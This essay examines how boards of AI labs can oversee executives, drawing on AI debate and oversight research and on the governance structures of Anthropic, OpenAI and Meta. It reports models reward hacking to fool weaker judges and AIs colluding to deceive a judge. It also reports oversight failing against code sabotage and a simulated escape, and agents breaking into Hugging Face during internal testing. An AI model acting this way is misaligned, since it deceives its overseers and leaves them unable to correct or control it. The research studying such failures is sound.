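A good speaker can still win a debate with a bad case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, a logical fallacy or sheer length. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had first tested the tricks on AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one, so ordinary rhetoric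 may have less effect.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This could affect board oversight, because the chief executive usually speaks first in a boardroom.

A person who faces the same judges repeatedly can also learn what they will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model learned to write wrong answers that the judge approved, and its accuracy eventually fell even as its rewards rose. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised the model's best accuracy by about two percentage points.

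Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited the critic to 150 words, though they accept that this sometimes stopped it from explaining itself properly.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines whether how easily a judge is fooled depends more on its own ability or on the gap between it and the model it judges. In one of twelve pairings of small models, the judge's approval rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while the answers became less accurate. Across the pairings, better judges tended to be harder to fool. Ability was more strongly linked to this than the gap was, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. If the pattern holds for people, learning more about AI should make directors harder to fool, even if the executive remains far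 more capable.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models of different strength play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They rated the models' general ability on the chess rating scale, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if the overseers made the best possible use of a chain of intermediate models.

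| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding sabotage hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

An overseer's chances are even worse against stronger systems. Nobody can place a chief executive and a board on this scale, and a model acting out an escape only loosely resembles a real attempt. But the large differences between the games suggest that an overseer should choose the contest carefully. In the debate game, smarter judges did better, while smarter debaters gained no advantage over them. In the code game, smarter saboteurs gained more from their ability than smarter inspectors did.

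A chain of overseers also fails if any link fails. Suppose a board relies on a committee, the committee on a head of safety, and the head of safety on a testing team. If each link works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works 73 percent of the time.

### Expert checks and imperfect teachers

Debate experiments need questions with known answers. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used a more general design based on Cotra's idea of sandwiching. Non-experts use an AI model to answer questions that they couldn't answer well alone. Experts who know the answers take no part until the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. The experimenters then learn whether the non-experts unknowingly approved false answers.

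In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues tried another approach, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They had a weak AI model label training examples, sometimes wrongly, and trained a stronger model on those labels. If the stronger model only copied the labels, it would also learn the mistakes. The hope is that it has already learned enough about the subject to infer the intended labels. Elasky and colleagues describe the result as evidence that weak supervision can draw out a strong model's abilities.

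Researchers working on oversight now treat both methods as background. They have moved on to using debate during training, as Kenton and colleagues did, and to studying which judges debate helps.

### What a board could copy

An ordinary board meeting resembles consultancy, since the directors usually consider a single proposal, as the Israeli board minutes showed. The debate experiments suggest a different procedure for a major release. The chief executive would write the case for it, and a well-informed opponent, perhaps a senior researcher or an outside evaluator, would write the case against. Both would have the same files and the same short word limit. Half the directors could read the objections first, so that neither side always had the advantage of being read first.

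Of these methods, debate has the most evidence behind its use with executives. In several experiments, people judged better after hearing two informed opponents than after hearing one adviser. But the debaters were usually AI systems, and the evidence about human debaters is mixed. Kenton and colleagues recount that in 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates helped when the human debaters were strong. None of these experiments involved company directors making real decisions about their company's future.

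The directors could also vote privately before they talk. When Carro and colleagues combined the individual verdicts of people who had read the same debate, the majority's accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident people's verdicts produced 65 percent. A further discussion of three to ten minutes didn't improve accuracy. Boards can talk for much longer, so discussion might still help them, but a private vote takes little effort and shows the chair who disagrees.

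Boards often prefer to be unanimous, and that preference may be harmful. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of one AI model reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion without a forced consensus raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Both results come from AI judges and are only suggestive for people, but they give boards a reason to want directors with different backgrounds and to record dissent.

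Directors who cannot follow a technical argument might do better with a joint statement from their advisers than with a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest AI judges did about six points better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The Israeli directors did something similar when they told their quarrelling accounting experts to agree on one set of assumptions. A board that tries this should ask for a list of the points still in dispute, because otherwise the more forceful expert may pressure the other into agreeing.

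Another idea is to judge the steps of an argument instead of its conclusion. Irving and colleagues show how a dispute about a huge calculation can be narrowed to one small fact. Suppose the chief executive tells the board that a model passed all 1,024 required safety tests, and a critic says this is false. The directors can't read all 1,024 test reports, so they ask the critic which half contains the failure, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds only one test is left, and the directors can read its report themselves.

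The procedure works only if the critic can see the files and nobody can alter them. Irving and colleagues remark that two parties can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The conclusion must also consist of facts that the directors can check, such as whether the model passed every test. A forecast that the model will behave as well in ordinary use as it did in the tests doesn't meet this condition, because even if the board divides it into smaller claims, it will still reach one that needs expert judgement.

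The evidence for judging steps comes mostly from mathematics, but there is a hint in the detective study that it may help elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Attention to evidence may have improved their judgement, or careful readers may simply notice evidence more.

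A board could adapt sandwiching by reviewing a random sample of past decisions every year. It would give outside experts the complete files, ask them to decide again, and compare their conclusions with what it had believed at the time. Unlike an ordinary audit, which checks whether the executive's report was accurate, this review would also show whether the directors understood it.

The number of decisions limits what sampling can reveal. If one decision in twenty rests on a misleading account, and experts always notice when they check it, a check of ten decisions has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 59 checks, and no lab makes that many major releases a year. Labs make many smaller decisions, such as waiving a test or classifying an incident, so the board could sample those and have experts examine every major release. This approach is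 a sensible extension of the experiments, but the experiments don't show that it makes directors better at judging.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is the hardest of these methods to apply to executives. A board could explain its reasons in a few well-understood cases and expect the executive to apply the same principles to cases the directors can't follow. Good boards probably do this already. But training changes the AI model, whereas a chief executive can understand the directors' principles without sharing them.

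### Where executives differ from AI systems

A board's task is easier than the AI researcher's in several ways. Researchers are preparing for systems that surpass every human expert, whose work no person could check unaided. No chief executive surpasses every expert. Other people have trained frontier models, and a board with enough money can hire some of them to explain the evidence or argue the other side. At OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI researchers was already on the board.

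A chief executive also works within laws and customs that people built to control other people. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have compared the goals that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, because designers can't specify in advance what the system should do in every situation, and no contract can cover every situation either. Courts and shared norms fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A chief executive's contract needn't mention forging test results, because everyone knows that it is forbidden and that a court would agree. An AI system lacks that background unless its designers manage to supply it.

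Reputation and competition help too. An executive who deceives one board may struggle to get another job, and a rival may expose false claims about a product. But these pressures are weakest where a lab's board most needs them. There is no established custom for how many weeks to test a new kind of model, and when competitors are also in a hurry, a lab may lose more to them by releasing slowly than by releasing carelessly.

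AI researchers can also make the two sides of a debate equally skilled. In Khan and colleagues' main tests and in Carro and colleagues' experiment, both debaters were copies of the same model. A board can't copy its chief executive, and if the executive is a much better speaker than the critic, the directors may reject a correct objection because the critic put it badly. A written exchange reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

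Researchers can also ask a model the same question a thousand times, swap the order of the arguments, and change one detail to see whether the answer changes. They can do this in a closed test environment, though the model may recognise that it is being tested. A board can't repeat questions to a chief executive in the same way, because the executive remembers the earlier ones and knows who is asking. The board also sees the executive make each decision only once, under conditions that won't recur.

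The critic's rewards also differ. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic gained exactly what the other side lost, but an employee who wins an argument against the chief executive in front of the board may gain nothing and lose their career. To give the critic a real incentive to challenge the chief executive, the board would have to control the critic's pay and job security. Ellul and Yerramilli's findings about the pay and standing of bank risk officers are consistent with this.

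Debate also fails if the two sides secretly cooperate. Engels and colleagues list this among the limits of their experiment, because advanced AI systems might work together to deceive a judge. Cotra reports the same worry among pessimists, who expect scheming AIs to help one another once they are strong enough. A chief executive can arrange this more easily, by choosing a friendly critic, settling the main points beforehand or promoting people who don't object too strongly. In November 2023, Altman's side won because nearly all the staff threatened to leave, without having to defeat anyone in a debate.

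In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the training process changed the model automatically after an AI judge reached a verdict. Directors, by contrast, usually rely on the chief executive to carry out their verdicts.

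## Do independent or expert directors close the gap?

People who want stronger boards at AI labs usually ask for directors who are independent of the company, or for directors who understand AI. Both qualities are hard to find in one person. Most people who know how a frontier model is built and tested learned it at a lab, and many of them still own shares in one, have friends on its staff or might want to work there again. A retired judge has none of these ties, but she probably can't tell a strong safety test from a weak one.

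### What each quality can fix

Expertise mainly narrows the capability gap. It can also narrow the information gap a little, because someone who has run safety tests knows which results should exist and can ask for the missing ones. It doesn't narrow the power gap. Ilya Sutskever understood OpenAI's models as well as anyone when he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and three days later he signed the staff's letter threatening to leave.

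Independent directors have fewer reasons to keep quiet, because someone whose salary and savings don't depend on the company loses less by voting against its chief executive. But independence doesn't give a director any knowledge, so it is most useful to one who already has the facts and a vote that can affect the outcome.

The studies of ordinary companies are consistent with this. Outside directors tended to do harm where a company was hard to understand, but outside directors who knew the industry seemed to help if they sat on the committee that did the work.

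A board could mix the two kinds of director, with perhaps two AI experts who have some ties to the industry and five independent directors without that expertise. The independent directors would depend on the experts for technical judgement, so they would need to know what each expert stood to gain from a decision. They would also learn more from two experts who often disagree than from two who trained at the same lab.

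### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has divided independence and expertise between two groups. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Two special shares, which carry no right to profits, largely determine who controls the company.

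Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it wanted to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust has five seats, and in October 2026 four were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*).

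None of the four trustees made a career in AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which requires judging people more than models. But trustees who can't assess a technical argument may struggle to recognise a director who can.

A company called Founder LLC holds the Class F share on behalf of seven of Anthropic's founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that its weight adjusts to stay at that figure if Anthropic issues more shares. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, doesn't control it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the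 ordinary shareholders.

The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6 percent of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61 percent.

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that Anthropic added the founder share after the first draft, with no fixed end date. The share begins to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and the company takes it back after another 450 days.

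In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is plausible as a claim about expertise, since Jared Kaplan is the company's chief scientist and Christopher Olah leads its research into what happens inside AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts that the seven founders also left OpenAI in 2020 and have sometimes broken with other labs over safety.

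But all seven work at Anthropic, so the people with the most votes are largely the people the board is supposed to oversee. Each also has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). They have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, but that would still leave each of them about $4 billion from a $20 billion stake. A founder who cares about the causes that receive the rest also has a reason to want a high share price. So the founders can't judge themselves independently, though their knowledge may make them good judges of a model.

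### The seventh director

News reports on the prospectus seem to disagree about how many directors the trust controls. NPR reports that the trust controls four of the seven seats and the founders effectively control the other three. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News says the trust and the shareholders control three each. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but can't appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

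The two descriptions are compatible. Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) explains that the trust elects four directors, but that one of those seats has special safeguards, including an employee vote if the company and the trust can't agree on who should fill it. The trust therefore has full control of only three seats.

| Seats | Who fills them | Can the trust replace the director alone? |
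|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Yes |
| 1 | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | No |
| 3 | Shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1 percent | No |

The fourth seat matters because the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on it, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the independent trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". This exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits the trust.

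### Who can override the trust?

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, a supermajority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' agreement. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's lawyers called this a kind of failsafe against the trustees and said the required supermajority would grow over time.

The founders are now central to any override of the trust. NPR reports that dissolving it requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders entitled to vote. NPR doesn't say whether the founders' own 50.1 percent counts towards that majority. If it does, the seven could dissolve the trust without anyone else's support. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor,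 likewise told NPR that the two groups could together neutralise the trustees' rights in a dispute over a risky model. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of shares that votes only on limited matters, and overriding the trust is probably one of them.

Not every override is a defect, because trustees can also go wrong. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) about the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. After a political decision by Ben & Jerry's, seven American states sold pension investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Fried complained that the board's members could do whatever they liked, however much it cost the owner, and that nobody could easily remove them. He thought OpenAI's old board had the same problem.

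Anthropic's arrangement answers that complaint by letting the founders and employees correct the trustees. But in a dispute about whether to delay a profitable model, the founders and employees have more money at stake than almost anyone else. The employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. Requiring a court, a regulator or some other disinterested body to agree to an override would protect the company from bad trustees without giving the decision to the people who would gain most from the release.

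The requirement that all seven founders agree still protects the trust. A single founder who sided with the trust could save it, even if the others outvoted that founder on how to use the Class F share.

### Counting the votes to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the same in 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Only the board can dismiss him, and a majority of a full board of seven is four votes.

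Suppose the trustees have lost confidence in the chief executive and the founders have not. The trustees can't tell directors how to vote, but they can replace three of them with people who share the trustees' view, which gives the trustees three votes. The shareholders' three directors, whom the founders can elect and replace, would presumably vote to keep him.

The seventh director then has the deciding vote. If that director supports dismissal, it passes four to three. If not, the trustees can't replace the director without the nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. A deadlock over the seat may go to the employees, and at OpenAI nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive.

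Excluding Amodei from the vote because of his conflict of interest might not change the result. If the seventh director and the other two shareholder-elected directors sided with him, the vote would tie three to three and the motion would fail. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the trust's seats was vacant in early October. A vacancy like this usually helps the chief executive, because only the trust's side loses a possible vote.

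If four of the seven founders instead turned against Amodei, they could direct the Class F share and, over time, replace the shareholders' three directors. Those three wouldn't be a majority either, so the founders would also need the seventh director or at least one of the trust's three. If the founders and the trustees agreed, they would have at least six votes, and Amodei couldn't block them on the board.

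So neither group can be sure of removing him without the other. The arrangement makes a sudden dismissal like Altman's much less likely, and Anthropic seems to have wanted that. Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, though she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. But the arrangement also leaves the trust weakest when the founders are united behind a chief executive who the trustees think is wrong. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the trouble of removing them, and may not be able to remove a majority.

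Even a successful vote could be reversed within days. The founders could try to dissolve the trust, though Amodei would need all six other founders to agree. The founders could also leave, and many of the staff might follow.

Gadinis credits the agreement between the trust and the founders with helping Anthropic hold back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for several months in 2026. He adds that the company believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time. The delay is encouraging evidence about the founders' intentions, but we can't learn much from it about the trust's power, because the trust wasn't trying to stop anything the founders wanted.

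### Who judges safety on Anthropic's board?

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The lead independent director is Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix and has been a director of Facebook and Microsoft.

Narasimhan's background may be more useful than it first appears. Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He must have dealt with teams that badly wanted their product to succeed and with ambiguous trial results. He would know to ask who designed a test, and whether the team decided what would count as failure before it saw the results. But a drug company faces a regulator that sets the standard of proof and checks the data, while a director at an AI lab may have to decide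 what the standard should be.

None of the three has worked as an AI researcher. A fourth director, Jay Kreps, came from the software industry and resigned in May 2026; loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. If so, the board lost one of its more technical members because of the kind of ties that technical people tend to have.

The trust's directors don't have to meet the same standard of financial disinterest as the trustees who choose them. Hastings held only 9,410 shares before the listing, worth roughly $700,000 at the expected price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, and Financial Express mentions a proposed purchase of $3 million connected with Liddell. Hastings wouldn't personally profit from the fund's investment, and these sums may be small for directors this rich. Still, directors who must sometimes accept a lower share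 price for safety would be easier to trust if they had no stake in it.

It is also unclear how often a safety decision would reach the directors. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). He called the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve on it. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors, so the original choice may influence the trust for a long time.

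### OpenAI's expert directors

OpenAI has put technical experts on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the commercial company. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a model's release. He sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter doesn't sit on the commercial board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders when he judges a model. The separation isn't complete, because the foundation owns 26 percent of the company. If delaying a model lowers the company's value, it also lowers the value of the foundation's assets.

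A director who stays off the commercial board could also miss what its members hear. OpenAI addressed this by letting its newest safety director, Paul Christiano, observe the commercial board without a vote, so he can hear the case for a release without sharing responsibility for the profits.

Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He helped propose debate as a way to oversee AI and founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research nonprofit. Few people are better qualified to question a lab's safety evidence. He has also worked at OpenAI and served as an Anthropic trustee, which shows how hard it is to find an expert of his standing without ties to the labs.

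Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three, though he stresses that these are subjective guesses. He expects that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people, which could speed up progress enormously. He also worries that training systems to earn as much reward as possible can teach them to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well.

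A director with those beliefs has a strong reason to read the reports and ask hard questions. Willingness to do this is separate from expertise and independence, and in practice it may matter as much as either. Christiano's reputation may reassure outsiders more than his one vote should. He seems aware of this, since he writes that joining does not mean he endorses OpenAI's practices and that people should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

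His appointment can also be criticized as a conflict of interest. He joined the board while advising the US government, and he recuses himself from government matters concerning OpenAI. His statement doesn't discuss this arrangement. Recusal keeps him out of government decisions about OpenAI, but his advice about a competitor, or about rules for the whole industry, can also help or hurt the company. An adviser may learn confidential facts about other labs' models, and he can't forget them in OpenAI's board meetings. Each time he recuses himself, officials lose the advice of one of their best experts on one of the labs they most need to understand.

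The argument for accepting the conflict is that there are too few such experts to limit each to one role. A government adviser who sees several labs might also notice that one has fallen behind on safety. But that benefit depends on his using what he learned in confidence, which the other labs would fear. It would be better for an expert to hold only one of the two positions at a time. If he must hold both, the government should extend the recusal to OpenAI's direct competitors, even though that would leave him with much less to advise on.

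### When the chief executive holds the votes

Independent or expert directors make less difference at a company where the chief executive can replace them, as Elon Musk can at SpaceX, the owner of xAI. If an independent expert on that board discovered a serious danger and convinced every other director, they could tell Musk, complain publicly, resign or vote against him. But after such a vote, he could elect directors who agreed with him.

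This gap is more purely one of power than the gap at OpenAI in 2023. Altman's defenders had to win over hundreds of people, whereas a controlling shareholder needs only his own vote. At Anthropic, four founders must agree to use the Class F share, so the chief executive must keep the support of at least some colleagues who understand the technology, though these colleagues have stayed together for years.

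Mark Zuckerberg also controls shareholder votes at Meta. In October 2026 Meta announced a two-for-one share split that would give shareholders an extra non-voting share for every share they owned. Such a split helps a founder keep control while selling shares. Suppose a founder has 10 shares with ten votes each, and the public has 90 shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent. If he sells five of his shares and they become one-vote shares, he is left with 50 of 145 votes, or 34 percent. After a split like Meta's, he could instead sell 10 non-voting shares, which are also half of his stake, and still have 53 percent of the votes.

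A shareholder soon challenged the plan in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, were already in that court over a similar plan, but they were trying to increase their control seven years after the company went public. The Legal 500's columnist expects Meta's case to end differently because Zuckerberg already had the votes under the company's charter.

Even a victory for the shareholder would do little to improve oversight of AI at Meta. Zuckerberg would keep the votes he has now, and could lose control only gradually by selling shares. This kind of lawsuit also protects investors from an unfair change to their rights, so the court would have no reason to consider whether the directors could stop a dangerous model.

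Independent experts can still be somewhat useful on such a board. They may persuade the founder, who might prefer to learn of a problem from a director before the press reports it. By resigning, they would also warn investors and officials that something was wrong. A director who plans to rely on that threat should keep good records, because OpenAI's old board achieved little when it made an accusation without giving examples.

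### Directors with time and staff

An expert director who spends a few days a year on the company can read only a small part of the evidence. The corporate law scholars Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon proposed a different kind of director to address this problem in *Board 3.0: An Introduction* (2019). They called the advisory boards of the mid-twentieth century Board 1.0, and the boards of part-time independent monitors that replaced them Board 2.0. They argued that part-time monitors depend on management for information and rely heavily on the share price to judge management's performance.

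Gilson and Gordon suggested that listed companies add a few directors like those on the board of a company owned by a private equity fund. The fund's partners know the business in detail, have analysts to test management's claims, and make a great deal of money if the company does well. The new directors would serve beside the ordinary ones and sit on a committee that reviews strategy, with an office of analysts to support them.

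If an ordinary director spends 250 hours a year on the company and a full-time employee works 1,750, a board of seven part-time directors has as much working time as one employee. A full-time director with four analysts would have five times as much as that board.

For an AI lab, the analysts could matter more than the director. One expert can't know everything about cybersecurity, biology and model training, but a small team could cover much of it. The trade-off between expertise and independence is also easier to manage in a team. The board could hire people from several labs, so that they weren't all loyal to the same former employer, and require them to sell their shares in AI companies. It would be much harder to impose such terms on the few famous researchers whom every lab would like as a director.

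If the job goes to one named director with a staff, that director also has less excuse to leave the reading to others, as outside directors do in Harris and Raviv's model when there are many of them.

Gilson and Gordon's scheme would need changes to suit a lab, though. They wanted to motivate the new directors with shares that paid off in the long run, but at a lab this would give the director checking a release a reason to hope it went ahead. A fixed salary for a single long term would be safer, with the chief executive unable to cut the pay or renew the term. It would reward hard work less directly, so the board would need another way to judge the director's work, such as asking outside experts to review a few of their assessments each year.

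The new office also risks becoming a second management team and reducing the executive's initiative, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. The analysts could avoid most of this by leaving research plans alone and checking safety claims: whether the tests took place, what they found and whether the directors received a fair summary.

The comparison with private equity is weakest on power. A fund's directors get answers because the fund owns the company and can replace the chief executive. Without that ownership, the same analysts may wait weeks for a file. At SpaceX or Meta, they would mostly give the chief executive better advice, which he could ignore.

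The idea would be more promising at Anthropic, because the trust can protect three directors from the founders. One of those directors could work full time on safety, with staff the chief executive couldn't dismiss. In October 2026, one of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee was also running Novartis.

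## Can a board veto what it cannot evaluate?

Even a well-informed board can stop a model only if it has the power to intervene. A lab's board can hold four such powers: to dismiss the chief executive, to block a release, to stop training or internal use of a model, and to demand more evidence before anything goes ahead. Each power takes a different amount of technical understanding to use, and a board may hold one power without the others.

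### Four ways to say no

Directors can decide whether to dismiss a chief executive without technical training, because they are judging a person. But dismissal is too drastic a response to a disagreement about one model, and it may be reversed, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. A board therefore can't credibly threaten it before every release.

A right to block a release lets the board stop a model without dismissing the chief executive. To use it, the directors have to judge the model themselves or trust somebody who can. The decision also comes late, after the lab has paid for training and when customers may be expecting the product.

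Models can do harm before any release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, so a right to block releases would not have prevented it. OpenAI's incidents with rogue agents have come largely from internal testing, not from customers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Preventing such incidents requires the power to stop training or internal use. A part-time board will find this power the hardest to exercise, because staff decide every day which tests to run.

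Demanding more evidence takes the least expertise. A director who can't interpret a test result can still ask why the test left out an obvious case. The question works as a temporary veto only if the release has to wait for the answer; otherwise the executive can reply after the launch.

### Approving everything or blocking everything

Suppose a board can block releases but can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. To use invented numbers, releasing a safe model is worth 1 and releasing a dangerous one is worth −20. If the directors think 2 percent of models are dangerous, approving a release is worth 0.58 on average (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20). Every model looks the same to them, so they should approve them all. If they think 10 percent are dangerous, approving a release is worth −1.1 on average, so they should block them all. They should switch from approving to blocking when they think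 more than one in 21 models (a little under 5 percent) is dangerous.

Directors who approve everything add nothing to the executive's decision, and they will probably lose their veto or their seats if they block everything. They might also switch from one policy to the other because of a frightening news story, even if they had learned nothing about the model they were reviewing.

Directors don't have to become experts to escape this problem. Suppose an outside tester flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If 2 percent of models are dangerous, a board that blocks only flagged models gets 0.80 per release instead of 0.58. Yet 86 percent of the models it blocks will be safe. The board is right to block them given what it knows, but the executive will soon have a long list of false alarms to complain about. A delay and further tests would be a wiser response to an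 alarm than a permanent ban.

### What OpenAI's committee may halt

OpenAI has a board committee with an explicit power to stop releases. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the terms.

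The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

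The committee's power over training is less clear. Its oversight extends to development, and a pause in training might count as a safeguard, but neither set of terms mentions stopping a training run or the internal use of a model. Under the California memorandum, the committee is also to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The Foundation and the company were to set out that right in a contract.

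The attorney general is entitled to see that contract. The public has not seen it, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups that had campaigned against the restructuring. OpenAI also hasn't published the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company needs the committee's approval to restart a training run.

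It is also unclear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. If the company needs the committee's approval, the release has to wait. But Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release, and the committee can intervene. In that case, the release goes ahead unless the committee says no. The Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and OpenAI had not updated it by early September 2026.

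### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to the nonprofit and its mission. The company's directors must also consider shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. But according to Not For Private Gain, in early September 2026 Sam Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the company's board.

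Under the terms, Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors regularly receive. The terms also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to meet that condition.

The overlap makes the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors much weaker than it looks. To replace the company's board, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote themselves off it. Altman also helps choose the people who supervise him.

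The overlap should matter less on safety, because directors on both boards must put the mission first. But they have to keep two sets of duties apart, sometimes at the same meeting, and somebody has to decide which matters count as safety. A change to the training schedule could be a commercial or a safety question, depending on who describes it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, also run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. The California terms let the company's board decide which of its own members are independent.

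Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has staff of its own. The Foundation could probably provide some, because the California terms require the company to lend it the employees and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see safety oversight as the Foundation's job. He testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

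### Who decided in 2026?

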